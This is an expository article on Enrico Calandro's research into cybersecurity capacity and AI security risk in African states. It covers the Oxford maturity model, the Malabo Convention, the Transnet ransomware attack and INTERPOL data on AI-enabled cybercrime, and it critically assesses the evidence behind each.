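# Enrico Calandro on AI and Emerging-Technology Policy in African States

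## Calandro's work and the institutions behind it

Enrico Calandro is a digital policy researcher who has spent much of his career in Cape Town, studying how African governments regulate communications technology. His early research dealt with telecommunications policy and unequal access to the internet. He later turned to cybersecurity, and in 2022 he and Andrew Rens wrote a short paper on the security risks that artificial intelligence (AI) brings to African countries. These subjects all raise the practical question of whether a government has the staff, money, laws and offices to set and enforce rules for a new technology.

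Most of Calandro's evidence on that question comes from cybersecurity. Applying it to AI requires an inference, and much of the writing that makes this inference came from others at Research ICT Africa, the Cape Town think tank where he was a research manager and later a senior research associate.

### From telecommunications to cybersecurity

Calandro took a master's degree in communication sciences at the University of Perugia in Italy, then worked as a trainee in the European Commission's department for the information society and media. Research ICT Africa's biography of him also mentions a spell as a business developer in the private sector and a post in Namibia, where he advised the SADC Parliamentary Forum on technology under a United Nations cooperation scheme. SADC, the Southern African Development Community, is a regional body of 16 states, and the Forum brings together members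 of their national parliaments. His doctorate, from the University of Cape Town's Graduate School of Business, specialised in telecommunications policy. According to GFCE's profile *Enrico Calandro*, he took it within a programme on managing infrastructure reform and regulation. (GFCE is the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, an international network that links governments, companies and researchers working on cybersecurity.)

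By 2015 he was a research manager at Research ICT Africa, according to his Internet Governance Forum profile from that year. There he studied inequality in access to digital technology and how it affects development. From January 2017 he also led the think tank's Regional Academic Network on IT Policies, a group of university researchers interested in digital transformation.

His move into cybersecurity is clearest in his appointments. He joined GFCE's advisory board in June 2018 and became chair of its research committee in June 2020. In January 2020 he also joined the technical advisory board of a group of cybersecurity centres led by the University of Oxford. The group includes the Cybersecurity Capacity Centre for Southern Africa (C3SA) at the University of Cape Town. A speaker's biography for *The impact of unequal access to ICT infrastructure*, ITU's 2020 web discussion about COVID-19,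 lists him as co-director of C3SA.

His current position is less certain. C3SA's *Our people* and *Dr Enrico Calandro* both list him as co-director, but neither is dated. C3SA's November 2022 conference programme, *The Global Constellation Annual Conference on Cybersecurity Capacity Building* (2022), gives him two other titles, chair of the GFCE research committee and project lead at Cyber4Dev, a European Union project that helped governments outside the EU improve their cybersecurity. He was still speaking for Cyber4Dev in September 2023. The project ended on 26 January 2024, according to Capacity4dev's *Cyber Resilience for Development (Cyber4Dev)* (2023), an entry on the European Commission's development website. No dated public source establishes what post he has held since, so the co-directorship is best treated as a position he held in the early 2020s and may still hold.

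Calandro has studied programmes that help states with cybersecurity, chaired a committee that set research priorities for such programmes, and led work on one of them. He therefore writes about the field with inside knowledge and a stake in it.

### Research ICT Africa and C3SA

Research ICT Africa has operated for about two decades. It collects data and indicators on how Africans use digital technology and uses them to produce policy research, with the stated aim of "digital equality and data justice in Africa". It has no regulatory powers, but it influences policy through submissions, briefings and workshops, such as a September 2020 workshop on the digital economy held with the SADC Parliamentary Forum.

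Cybersecurity entered its programme through a "cyber policy think tank" initiative funded by Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC). C3SA grew out of the same period. *AI risk and cybersecurity*, a 2022 Research ICT Africa paper by Calandro and Rens, traces the centre to a collaboration between Research ICT Africa and the Oxford Martin School, a research school at the University of Oxford. C3SA describes itself as a research consortium hosted by the University of Cape Town. The undated staff list and the 2022 conference programme both name Wallace Chigona, a professor of information systems at the university, as its director. The centre remains active, with a webinar on cyber safety in South African schools scheduled for October 2026.

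C3SA got its main research tool, the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model (CMM), through its connection to Oxford. The model rates a country's cybersecurity in five dimensions. C3SA reported that by November 2022 assessors had applied it in 120 countries, more than 20 of them in Africa, and that African countries had generally scored poorly.

### Capacity, strategies and laws

Cyber capacity building means training, technical help, model laws and funding meant to improve a country's ability to secure its networks. Calandro (2023) described the Cyber4Dev project's work in this field in *Building Cyber Resilience for Development*, a set of slides for a conference of the EU's cybersecurity agency. The project's experts helped governments draft national cybersecurity strategies and action plans, and ran crisis exercises for decision-makers. They also set up and trained incident response teams,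 which prevent, analyse and respond to attacks. The technical courses extended to detecting compromised systems and securing industrial control equipment. A Northern Irish public body delivered the project with government agencies from Estonia, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. It had a budget of about €11 million and ran for a little over six years.

On a panel at the 2022 C3SA conference, a donor, a Cyber4Dev expert and the head of Botswana's incident response team discussed two assessments carried out in Botswana. One measured the maturity of incident management, and the other used a British Home Office method to assess national cyber risk. The assessments were meant to show what the country lacked before decisions were made on training and advice. The organisers also asked what such methods leave out and how countries might come to use them without outside help.

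Donors do not always work in such an orderly way. *The future of cyber capacity building*, published by the EU Institute for Security Studies, describes a field that grew up inside separate communities, including international security, criminal justice and information technology, whose efforts have become more fragmented over time. In 2023, partly in response to this kind of problem, Calandro recommended that EU projects abroad build their courses around the European Cybersecurity Skills Framework, a common description of cybersecurity jobs and the skills they need, so that different projects would share a vocabulary. He added that this would support the EU's ambition to become a "global reference body" on cyber skills and standards.

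That recommendation is in slight tension with a warning from his own think tank. Research ICT Africa's *As global cyber conflict breaks out, AI technologies bring new risk* (2022), an unsigned post, warned that African countries would import AI technology and adopt foreign policy tools without examining what either meant for their security. Adopting an imported list of job skills is a much smaller step than importing an AI system, but a government that does so still accepts someone else's view of what its institutions should look like.

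Capacity building aims at institutional readiness, meaning that a state has the bodies, staff, money, laws and clear responsibilities needed to carry out a policy. A country can receive a lot of training and remain unready, for instance if the trained staff leave or if two ministries each believe the other is in charge. For another panel at the 2022 conference, on which Calandro sat, the organisers attributed African governments' limited part in international cyber negotiations to low internet access, too few skills and resources in the responsible institutions, and a lack of political will. Training can help with the lack of skills, but much less with the lack of political will.

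Readiness is also why the difference between a strategy and a law matters so much in this literature. A national strategy is a government's published plan, which states aims and usually assigns tasks, but citizens cannot ordinarily sue over it and regulators cannot fine anyone under it. A law creates duties and powers that courts and public authorities can enforce. A government may therefore publish a cybersecurity strategy without ever passing the law or funding the response team that the strategy describes. The conference organisers asked panellists about the development of African cybersecurity strategies and, separately, about their implementation.

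A national AI strategy, like a national cybersecurity strategy, is a government plan, in this case for developing, using and regulating AI. It is therefore reasonable to ask the same questions that researchers have asked about cybersecurity strategies, such as who is responsible and with what budget. The answers may differ because AI strategies are written by different people and often handled by different ministries, so a poor record in one field is only weak evidence about the other.

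### The Malabo Convention

The African Union is the continental organisation of 55 member states. Its main instrument in this area is the 2014 Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, known as the Malabo Convention after the capital of Equatorial Guinea, where the Union adopted it.

The treaty covers three subjects. Its chapter on electronic transactions sets rules for online commerce and electronic contracts. The chapter on personal data requires each state party to establish an independent data protection authority and gives individuals rights over information that others hold about them. The chapter on cybersecurity and cybercrime commits states to draw up a national cybersecurity policy and a strategy for carrying it out, and to criminalize conduct such as breaking into computer systems.

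The Convention binds only the states that ratify it, and even they must turn most of its provisions into domestic legislation. It took nine years to get the fifteen ratifications it needed, and it entered into force in June 2023 (GFCE's *Global Cyber Expertise Magazine*, 2024), by which time the technology had changed. The data protection chapter restricts decisions with legal effects that rest solely on automated processing, but the treaty has no provisions written for AI as an instrument or target of attack. In *AI security risk in Africa*, a policy brief for Research ICT Africa, Timcke (2025) argues that the African Union should revise the treaty for that reason.

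### The Just AI project

Research ICT Africa took up AI as a subject of its own through the Africa Just AI project. Artificial Intelligence for Development in Africa (AI4D Africa), a programme that IDRC and Sweden's development agency, Sida, launched in 2020, funded the project. AI4D lists the grant as CA$1,247,800, and Connected by Data, a partner organisation, describes the project as three years long in its account, *Research ICT Africa*.

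The project aimed to create an AI policy think tank that worked from African history and conditions. It would study how the harms and opportunities of AI fall unevenly between and within countries, and help build the local ability to govern and develop the technology. The plan included cybersecurity from the beginning. AI4D's *Just AI Center*, the funders' description of the project, gives data and cybersecurity as examples of issues that affect "the global public good". The researchers would analyse these issues by looking at power, interests and institutions.

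Calandro's earlier work connects with AI in the paper he and Rens wrote for the project. They proposed to start from Research ICT Africa's cybersecurity research, establish what cybersecurity standards and capacity existed in Africa, and then identify the gap between these and what AI threats required. They called the wider subject "AI security risk", which covers attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, harm from AI that fails or that people trust too much, and the economic and political effects of all these.

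The project has since expanded beyond its first grant. Research ICT Africa's *Africa Just AI* now lists IDRC and a body called Global Research and Technology Development as supporters. The project now works directly on national AI strategies through the Just AI Lab, which began in October 2025 and carries out policy analyses for them country by country, according to Research ICT Africa's *Africa Just AI Lab*. Two policy briefs followed in August 2026, one on AI-enabled surveillance and the other on how public procurement shuts small African firms out of AI markets.

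### Who wrote what

Calandro's authorship is clearest in the cybersecurity work. He and Berglund published a study of cyber capacity building in the SADC region in 2019. In 2022 C3SA issued a report on cybersecurity capacity. Calandro signed its foreword as co-director, which shows that he endorsed the report but not that he wrote its findings.

The paper with Rens is the only text on AI known to name Calandro as an author. It is a concept note, a short document in which researchers set out what they intend to study and why. It contains a proposed classification of risks and an argument about who bears them, but no data. The unsigned post of March 2022 shares much of the note's wording, including the claim that AI security risk tends to fall on those least able to reduce it. Calandro may have contributed to the post, but it does not credit him.

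The named authors change after 2022. Research ICT Africa's *The risks of AI-cybersecurity gaps to the developmental state project*, a policy paper on the 2021 cyber-attack on Transnet, South Africa's state-owned freight company, appeared in May 2023 on a web page that credits no individual authors. Scott Timcke, a researcher at the think tank, wrote a journal article that year with Rens and Mark Gaffley. In October 2023 the organisation sent the United Nations advisory body on AI a paper titled *Submission on AI security risk in Africa and global governance*. Timcke alone wrote the policy brief that followed in July 2025. The submission and the brief both use Calandro and Rens's 2022 term in their titles, which is evidence of a shared research programme but doesn't make the later arguments Calandro's.

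In a 2024 blog post, *New technologies old injustices*, Timcke credits Rens, Calandro and Gaffley with the view that advances in software will do most to worsen mundane risks. He gives the example of using AI to generate fake correspondence, which is far more ordinary than the autonomous attacks that attract attention.

Calandro's only known writing on AI is a research plan he co-wrote, and no publication by him on national AI strategies has been found. Journal articles or preprints since 2022 could add to this record.

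## Studies of cybersecurity capacity in Southern Africa

In 2019 Calandro and Berglund tried to explain why cyber capacity building had not brought national policies closer together in the SADC region. Closer alignment would help because cyber-attacks often cross borders. Police investigating an attack may need evidence from a neighbouring country, and they are more likely to get it if both countries treat the same acts as crimes and each has an office that handles such requests.

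### The 2019 study

Calandro and Berglund reviewed documents on all 16 SADC states to map each one's policies and institutions. They also invited 19 people to give interviews, and five did.

Only three of the states had a national cyber policy or strategy. Three had a dedicated cybersecurity institution, while in seven it was unclear which body was responsible. Six had neither built nor announced an incident response team.

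These counts are the strongest part of the study, since another researcher could repeat the mapping and check them. But the other ten states may not all have had working teams, because some governments may have announced a team and gone no further. A document search cannot easily distinguish a government that has not decided who is in charge from one that has decided but published nothing. The safest reading of the figure of seven is that an outsider, such as a foreign police force, would have struggled to find out whom to call in those states. The counts date from 2019, so they do not show what each state has today.

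Calandro and Berglund attributed the lack of common policies partly to unequal connectivity. A government whose banks and tax office depend on the internet has an urgent reason to regulate cybersecurity, whereas one with few citizens online may reasonably have other priorities. The two are unlikely to want the same law at the same time. The inequality is well documented, including in Calandro's earlier research on access. Its effect on policy is harder to establish, because the study did not compare SADC with a region where capacity building had produced common rules.

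Calderaro and Craig (2020), in *Transnational Governance of Cybersecurity*, examined what explains states' levels of cyber capacity. They concluded that policymakers should look beyond national security and do more to strengthen education and technical skills in the global South. Their conclusion is compatible with the connectivity explanation, since countries with few people online probably train few network engineers. But it suggests a different remedy, because better internet coverage alone will not produce people who can run an incident response team.

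Calandro and Berglund also blamed competing donor agendas. If one donor pays for a cybercrime law and another for an incident response team, and neither consults the other, a state can end up with measures that do not fit together and that differ from its neighbour's. The EU Institute for Security Studies' description of a fragmented field lends this some support, but it concerns capacity building in general, and five interviews are weak evidence of how competition between donors affected 16 countries. Governments also choose which offers of help to accept, so they may share some of the responsibility.

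The explanation that relies most on interpretation involves technology companies promoting their own technologies, including AI. It is plausible, because a supplier gains when a country's policy favours what it sells, but demonstrating it would require evidence such as procurement records or drafts of a policy from before and after a company lobbied. AI appears here as a product that companies wanted to sell, three years before Calandro and Rens wrote about its risks. This is not a finding about how any SADC state regulates AI.

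The last explanation concerned the use of cybercrime laws for surveillance. The text of these laws can support part of this argument, because it shows what powers the police have and whether a judge must approve their use, but not how often the police use them or against whom. The claim that surveillance prevented common policies requires a further inference, though the reasoning is easy to follow. A government that values a law for domestic control has little reason to replace it with a regional standard that has stronger safeguards.

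### How the maturity model works

The University of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) developed a maturity model that grades a state's cybersecurity capacity, whereas a count of strategies and teams shows only whether the state has them. GCSCC's *Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations (CMM)* (2021) divides national capacity into five dimensions, which contain 23 factors in all.

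| Dimension | Main subjects | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and strategy | National strategy, incident response, critical infrastructure, defence | 4 |
| Culture and society | Attitudes to risk, trust in online services, personal information, reporting of cybercrime, media | 5 |
| Knowledge and capabilities | Public awareness, education, professional training, research | 4 |
| Legal and regulatory frameworks | Legislation, the capacity to enforce it, cooperation against cybercrime | 4 |
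| Standards and technologies | Technical standards, security controls, software quality, network resilience, the security market, disclosure of flaws | 6 |

Most factors break down into aspects. Each aspect has indicators for each of five stages: start-up, formative, established, strategic and dynamic. An indicator is a specific condition that, in most cases, a country either can or cannot prove it meets. To reach a stage, the country needs evidence for every indicator at that stage. Reviewers collect the evidence through desk research and meetings in the country, then write a report with ratings and recommendations.

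The factor on incident response and crisis management has three aspects: how a country identifies and classifies incidents, how it organises its response, and whether its plans for national crises include cyber-attacks. In organising its response, a country at the start-up stage has no national body, though a few companies or ministries may have their own arrangements. At the formative stage, a national team may exist, but it is short of money and skills and is still working out its procedures. At the established stage, the team has the resources, skills, documented procedures and legal authority to deal with the incidents the country is likely to face, as well as agreed ways of working with other public bodies and with companies.

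If a government has set up a team, hired analysts and sent them on courses abroad, but no law allows the team to do its work, this aspect stays at the formative stage however good the analysts are. A new law might change the rating. The higher stages depend on what the team does beyond handling incidents. At the strategic stage, it runs exercises across sectors, and the country recognises it as an authority on the subject. At the dynamic stage, the government adapts its response as threats change and contributes to international good practice.

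The same rule prevents a government from getting a good rating merely by publishing a strategy. Publication meets one condition for the established stage, but the government must also have assessed country-specific risks, taken account of the needs of business and civil society, and started a programme to carry the strategy out. A separate aspect, implementation, requires a published plan with named bodies and budgets, and a coordinating body with enough authority to hold the others to account. The three SADC states that had a policy or strategy in 2019 might therefore have received quite different ratings.

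This makes the CMM a better measure of institutional readiness than a simple count, but its ratings still depend on judgement. Reviewers must decide, for example, what "sufficient authority" means in a particular government. A larger problem affects the start-up stage, the lowest on the scale. GCSCC's definition of this stage covers countries that have taken no concrete action and allows that there may be no observable evidence, so a secretive government with a competent team could look much like one with no team.

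According to GCSCC, reviewers had carried out more than 120 reviews in more than 85 countries by 2021. C3SA's later figure of 120 countries may therefore be the number of reviews, since some countries were reviewed more than once.

### C3SA's study of the region

C3SA applied the model to the SADC region in 2021 and published its report the following year, with a foreword by Calandro. The researchers combined older assessments with interviews, drawing on the CMM and the Global Cybersecurity Index, in which ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, compares countries largely by their governments' answers to a questionnaire. According to Cybil Portal's *Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Report for Countries in the Southern Africa Development Community*, the project's entry in a public register of capacity-building work, the study covered all five dimensions. This level of detail was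 intended to allow the report to recommend specific steps to governments on each aspect.

C3SA's general finding that African countries had scored poorly is of limited use to a government, because a country's capacity can be much stronger in one dimension than in another. A country may have a thorough cybercrime law but no university course that trains people to investigate the crimes. The dimensions also depend on each other. A public awareness programme cannot reach the established stage without explicit links to a national cybersecurity strategy, so a country without a strategy scores lower in more than one dimension.

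Older assessments let researchers cover 16 countries without starting from scratch in each, but they make the countries difficult to compare. GCSCC revised the CMM in 2021 for the first time since 2016, so reviews from before 2021 used different indicators. Two countries placed at the same stage in different years may have met different conditions. The Global Cybersecurity Index also complicates comparison because it draws on governments' own accounts of their laws and institutions, which are not evidence that those laws and institutions work.

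Interviews can bring an old assessment up to date, although an official in one ministry may know little about another. Officials may also have reasons to slant their answers, because a high rating brings credit and a low one can help justify a request for money. According to GCSCC, an independent study for the British foreign ministry listed evidence for more funding among the benefits of a CMM review. Cybil Portal's description of the CMM as a way to "objectively evaluate the status of cybersecurity" is therefore too strong. GCSCC says that participants may need discussions to resolve their differences of opinion.

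### The extension to AI

GCSCC has since adapted its approach for AI in *The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* (March 2026), which has 59 indicators in ten areas. The centre developed them over two years, consulting more than 200 experts and trying the tool in three countries.

The Metric covers three ways AI affects a country's cybersecurity. Attackers can use it to work faster and on a larger scale. Organisations that adopt AI systems take on those systems' weaknesses, such as training data corrupted by an attacker. Defenders can also use AI, for example to detect unusual network activity. GCSCC treats disinformation, deepfakes and the large-scale exploitation of data as "broader risks", which fall outside most national cybersecurity strategies but may matter for crime and national security.

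Many of the requirements resemble those in the CMM. A state should have assessed the risks of AI in its economy, allocated money to deal with them, and given named bodies responsibility for policy that spans AI and cybersecurity. Its incident response system needs the resources to handle AI-related attacks. Police, prosecutors and courts need the skills to deal with AI-enabled crime, and the state should have reviewed its cybercrime, data protection and consumer laws and changed them where necessary. Some indicators go further into AI policy, covering the security effects of relying on AI from abroad, the concentration of the AI market in a few companies, and the possibility that some AI systems have become critical infrastructure.

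Other indicators lie partly or wholly outside a government's control. Companies should check the security of AI products before buying them and guard against "shadow AI", AI tools that staff use without approval. Insurers should offer cover against losses from AI-enabled attacks. The public should follow safe practices, and internet users should have confidence in online services that use AI. Confidence is an odd measure of readiness, because people can trust a service that does not deserve it. Calandro and Rens counted excessive trust in AI as part of the risk.

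The Metric has no maturity stages, so it shows which conditions a country meets but gives no grade. Five of the 59 indicators are easy to satisfy because a ministry could claim to meet them after a single meeting. They require only that someone has considered a matter, such as how AI tools might support incident response.

GCSCC intends the tool as a narrower companion to the CMM, for use with a full review or separately. *National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric*, GCSCC's web page on the prototype, describes a pilot as a two-day workshop with people from government, regulators, industry, civil society and universities. GCSCC's *Advancing AI Cybersecurity Readiness* describes a trial of this kind in Cyprus in March 2025, with focus groups at the offices of the national Digital Security Authority. Two days are probably enough to find the obvious gaps, but they are too few to check dozens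 of claims about a whole country.

The first trial of such an exercise took place in Mongolia in February 2025, a few months after the country's first CMM review. GCSCC's *Reviewing the Impacts of National AI Readiness Assessments* collected testimonials over the following twelve months. Participants reported that the trial had made AI a higher policy priority, and that discussion had moved from whether to introduce AI to questions such as the risk of relying on foreign services. The government declared 2026 the "Year of Big Data and AI" and began work on a national AI strategy, but it might well have done both without the trial, given how much attention AI was getting everywhere. GCSCC was also reviewing its own tool. The review counts it as a success that the United Kingdom and Japan, which paid for the work, deepened their engagement in Mongolia. This may not be a benefit, since donors'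 interests were part of the problem that Calandro and Berglund described in their 2019 study.

GCSCC brought the Metric to Southern Africa on 19 November 2025, at a workshop in Pretoria held with South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, a state research body. Policymakers, researchers, business leaders and cybersecurity practitioners discussed the prototype. They also discussed how to balance enthusiasm for AI with attention to its risks, explain those risks to non-technical people, and align AI and cybersecurity policy. Some of their concerns were about where data is stored and how much control a country has over the technology it uses. Participants wanted a tool that would suit emerging economies as well as developed ones, and better ways to measure the national indicators.

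The workshop was a consultation and did not produce an assessment of South Africa. GCSCC had by then carried out trials only in Mongolia, Cyprus and Mexico. Neither the March 2026 version of the Metric nor GCSCC's account of the workshop mentions Calandro, and his seat on an Oxford-led advisory board is not evidence that he worked on the Metric.

### From cybersecurity to AI

Governing AI takes some of the same institutions as cybersecurity. A state without an incident response team has nobody to warn hospitals that criminals are using AI to imitate their suppliers. Police who cannot investigate ordinary online fraud will be no better at investigating fraud that uses cloned voices. Weak cybersecurity is therefore fairly good evidence that a state is not ready for the security problems AI brings.

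A country can have an established cybersecurity strategy without having considered AI, because the CMM does not require a national strategy to address emerging technologies until the strategic stage, the fourth of five.

A large part of AI policy has little to do with attacks. If a welfare office uses software that wrongly rejects applicants, it harms them even if nobody has broken into the system. To correct such errors, a country needs a data protection authority or a court that can demand an explanation, and officials who understand the software well enough to judge the answer. An incident response team has no particular reason to have those powers or skills.

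Capacity also does not ensure that a government will use it well. Skilled investigators and wide legal powers help a state catch cybercriminals, but they can also help it watch its critics. According to Calandro and Berglund, some cybercrime laws in the region were used this way. Such a state might be quite capable of using AI for surveillance and have no intention of limiting that use.

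## The argument about AI security risk and the Transnet case

In 2022 Calandro and Rens worried that governments would assess AI with methods designed for ordinary cybersecurity and so miss some of the harm it could do. An incident response team looks for intruders, so it has little reason to investigate an AI system that fails on its own, or one that works as designed but that officials trust too much. The concept note that Research ICT Africa published that year therefore classifies the risks before it discusses who bears them.

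### The classification

Calandro and Rens sort the risks by the role AI plays. AI can be a threat, which in their terms means that it acts as the criminal. It can be a target, when attackers exploit a weakness in an AI system. People can use it as a means of attack, to break into networks or defraud someone, or as a means of defence, to detect intrusions and repair the damage. It can also do harm without an attacker, when it fails unexpectedly or people rely on it too heavily. Some of these categories overlap. If a criminal sets an AI agent to work and the agent carries out a fraud unaided, it could count as either a threat or a means of attack, and the note has no rule for deciding.

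Calandro and Rens also borrow the distinction between hard and soft power from international relations. Hard power is force or coercion, and they include cyber-attacks and the use of AI as a weapon in war in this category. Soft power ordinarily means influence through attraction or persuasion, but they apply the term to disinformation, political manipulation and mass surveillance. Surveillance fits badly there, since a government that watches its critics often means to intimidate them. Still, the distinction lets them include harms that an incident response team would never record, because a disinformation campaign can leave every network intact.

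To illustrate the classification, suppose a mobile-money company, which lets customers keep and send money by phone, buys an AI filter from a foreign supplier to block fraudulent transfers. The filter is a means of defence. Fraudsters who use a chatbot to write convincing messages in the company's name are using AI as a means of attack. If they send hundreds of small test payments to learn what the filter lets through, the filter becomes a target.

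The filter can also do harm even if no fraudster exploits it. Suppose the company handles a million transfers a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and the filter catches 90 per cent of the frauds but wrongly blocks 1 per cent of honest transfers. It stops 900 frauds and 9,990 honest payments, so about eleven in every twelve blocked transfers are honest. If the staff trust the filter and refuse to review its decisions, a market trader may be unable to pay her supplier for days. Security auditors might find nothing wrong, because nobody has broken in.

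### Who bears the risk

The trader did not choose the filter and cannot change it. Calandro and Rens's main claim is that AI security risk tends to fall on people in her position, especially in Africa, while those who create the risk avoid it or even profit from it. In the note, they assert this more than they argue for it. Most of the reasoning is in the unsigned post that Research ICT Africa published in March 2022.

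Calandro and Rens begin with the large technology companies, which in effect set security standards through the products they sell, because a buyer gets whatever protection the product has. They add standards bodies and companies that exercise power through technical protocols, and conclude that studying state institutions alone would overlook much of the power involved.

African governments then import these systems without examining their security. According to the post, they have more pressing priorities, such as cheap internet access, and lack the local capacity to develop AI themselves.

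When an imported system fails, the supplier is usually best able to fix it but may lose very little, while the users bear the loss and cannot change the system. According to the post, this also applies to people without internet access, because they still depend on electricity, telephone and banking systems that increasingly run on software.

There are good objections to this argument. A large supplier can often protect a system better than a small ministry could, so an imported product may reduce the risk of an attack while making the buyer more dependent. Suppliers also lose customers when their products fail badly. A government that signs a poor contract bears some responsibility for its terms.

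Calandro and Rens's note is a research plan, and they did not claim to have settled these questions. They had yet to produce the classification, which they said they "will devise". One way to test the argument would be to examine contracts, which show who is liable when a system fails and whether the buyer may inspect or modify it. Procurement records would show whether governments had examined the security of what they bought. Data on losses would have to account for income, since a rich customer can lose more money than a poor one and still suffer less.

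The best evidence would come from the same AI system failing in a rich country and a poor one. The claim would be supported if customers in the poor country got less compensation and waited longer for a repair. Researchers would need to make the same comparison for ordinary software, because unequal contracts are much older than AI. The claim would be wrong, or at least much weaker, if suppliers usually compensated African customers or if African regulators could usually force suppliers to correct faults.

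### The Transnet study

The Just AI project's most detailed study of a major security failure is about Transnet, the state-owned company that runs South Africa's ports, rail freight and fuel pipelines. In *The centrality of cybersecurity to socioeconomic development policy*, Timcke, Gaffley and Rens (2023) examined how the company had become vulnerable to the attack that disrupted its container terminals in July 2021. They drew partly on a working paper from April 2023, which they list as their own in the references. It is almost certainly the policy paper that appears on Research ICT Africa's website without a named author. Calandro was not an author of the article, but they thank him in the acknowledgements for his comments on drafts.

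The researchers used process tracing, which reconstructs the chain of events within a single case to find out how an outcome came about. They read what Transnet wrote about risks to its computer systems in its annual reports from 2009 to 2022, and compared it with the laws and policies of the time.

The government had often failed to carry out its own plans. A 2002 law provided for cyber inspectors, but the state never appointed any. Parliament approved a national cybersecurity framework in 2012, but the minister of state security did not publish it until December 2015. The Auditor-General later found that public bodies had made no progress towards the framework's objectives, partly because it had no timetable. A draft law contained measures to protect critical information systems, but the Cybercrimes Act of 2020 omitted them.

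Transnet's board had known about the company's technology problems for years. Its risk committee began to look at technological risks in 2009, and a year later the company decided to invest ZAR1.9 billion in software, licences and new computers over five years. In 2012 Transnet still described its infrastructure as inadequate. A 2017 dissertation cited in the study found that Transnet's divisions had outsourced services such as email and server management, mainly to save money and because they lacked skilled staff. In 2019 the company disclosed a ransomware outbreak and a clone of its website. In 2020 it named ageing technology and cybersecurity as weaknesses and proposed a plan to improve them.

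Ransomware infected several machines on Transnet's network on 22 July 2021. Such software encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. Within about a week the company had declared force majeure at its container terminals, meaning that events beyond its control excused it from its contracts. Durban, which handles more than half of South Africa's trade, was running at 10 per cent of capacity, and trucks took more than 14 hours to get in and out. UNCTAD's *Event*, a summary by the United Nations trade body, describes port workers tracking ships by hand and clearing cargo on paper. It also mentions violent unrest across the country the week before, which made the disruption worse. The minister responsible for Transnet said in August that the company had paid no ransom and had recovered about 90 per cent of its systems.

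The annual reports are good evidence that the board knew of the danger and acted late, because a company has little reason to invent its own failings. They are weaker evidence of what caused the breach. Timcke and colleagues chose not to investigate how the attackers got in, arguing that the policy environment mattered more, so it is hard to tell whether earlier spending would have kept them out. Poor security was also common in 2019–20, when the Auditor-General rated information security controls as concerning or worse at 79 per cent of 203 public bodies. The study does not compare Transnet with a similar company that escaped attack.

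Research ICT Africa sums up the policy paper's conclusion as "cybersecurity policy is industrial policy". Industrial policy is a government's effort to shape how its economy develops, and South Africa pursues it partly through state-owned companies. A mine cannot export its ore if the port cannot load it, and exporters in landlocked Zambia depend on the same port. The researchers therefore want economic planners to treat cybersecurity as their own concern instead of leaving it to the security services. They also want the state to take a central part in choosing security software for the companies it owns. Their conclusion depends on how much of the economy relies on Transnet, which the study documents well, and not on exactly how the attackers got in.

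The cost of the attack is less clear. *Bolstering South Africa's Cyber Defenses* (Timcke and Rens, 2024) cites an estimate that mining companies lost up to ZAR50 billion in export earnings over 12 months. But that figure covers rail and port delays in general, while the attack disrupted operations for about a week.

AI had no known part in the attack. The security company CrowdStrike said the ransom note resembled others from recent months and linked it to existing strains of ransomware, according to BloombergQuint's *‘Death Kitty’ Ransomware Linked to South African Port Attack*. The study discusses AI mainly as something Transnet hoped to use. The annual reports for 2018 and 2019 present it as an opportunity with few drawbacks, while the company was struggling to maintain its older systems. The case can therefore show how poorly prepared an important company was for attacks of any kind,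 including those that use AI, but not that AI makes attacks more frequent or more damaging.

Transnet also only partly fits the 2022 argument. Truck drivers and foreign exporters suffered from a failure they could not have prevented, as Calandro and Rens would expect. But a South African board and ministry made the decisions that Timcke and colleagues criticise. Foreign technology helped with the recovery, since Transnet rebuilt its servers using a Microsoft security package. Timcke (2023) wrote in *Neglected cybersecurity puts development at risk* that the poor eventually feel the burden of broken critical systems most acutely. That is plausible, because higher prices take a larger share of a small income, but the Transnet study did not measure prices, wages or jobs.

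### AI-enabled cybercrime since 2025

There is now more evidence on criminals' use of AI than Calandro and Rens had in 2022. Much of it is in INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), which draws on a survey of 36 African countries and data from security companies. INTERPOL (2026) announced in its press release that AI was enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa.

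The survey's 55 per cent figure probably means that authorities in 20 of the 36 countries surveyed had seen criminals use AI at least occasionally, not that AI featured in 55 per cent of cases. The survey's categories for AI use run from "never" to "frequently", and the figure is the sum of 47 per cent for "occasionally" (17 countries) and 8 per cent for "frequently" (three countries). Authorities could have given these answers even if AI featured in only one case in fifty. The true share might also be higher than they realise, because only 22 per cent of digital forensic units had a working knowledge of AI-driven threats, so many investigators may not recognise AI when they come across it.

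INTERPOL's figures on losses are also misleading. It reports that cybercrime losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, mainly because of AI-facilitated scams, stolen passwords and automated deception. These totals closely match the losses reported for two police operations. INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024) linked the first operation to almost $193 million in losses worldwide. The second, in 2025, involved nearly $485 million, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site.

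A single investment fraud in Zambia accounted for about $300 million of the 2025 total. Without it, losses would have been slightly lower than in 2024. INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025) describes the fraud as a scheme that used extensive advertising and several apps to lure people into cryptocurrency, and does not mention AI. The figures may reflect which cases the police uncovered more than how fast cybercrime grew.

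Individual cases are better evidence. In Uganda, a deepfake video of a prominent public figure promoted a fraudulent investment scheme that took more than $2 million. Criminals also used AI to combine real and invented personal details into false identities, which they used to open bank accounts and register SIM cards. Other threats in the report were not yet available to criminals. The report presents PromptLock, ransomware that uses AI to write its own code, as an emerging strain, but elsewhere describes it as an academic concept. The survey covers 2025, and the AI models available to criminals have improved since.

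Most of this evidence concerns AI as a means of attack. A police survey is unlikely to record AI systems that fail without an attacker, because failures such as a wrongly blocked payment are not crimes. That part of Calandro and Rens's classification needs evidence from other sources, such as complaints to banks and regulators.

Of the countries surveyed, 97 per cent reported mobile-money fraud. In Kenya, criminals obtained more than 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards and took an estimated $3.8 million from mobile wallets. Fraudsters often get control of a phone number by deceiving the phone company's staff. In *New technologies old injustices*, Rens, Calandro and Gaffley consider mundane risks like this the most susceptible to advances in software. AI can make such deception easier, but criminals evidently succeed without it.

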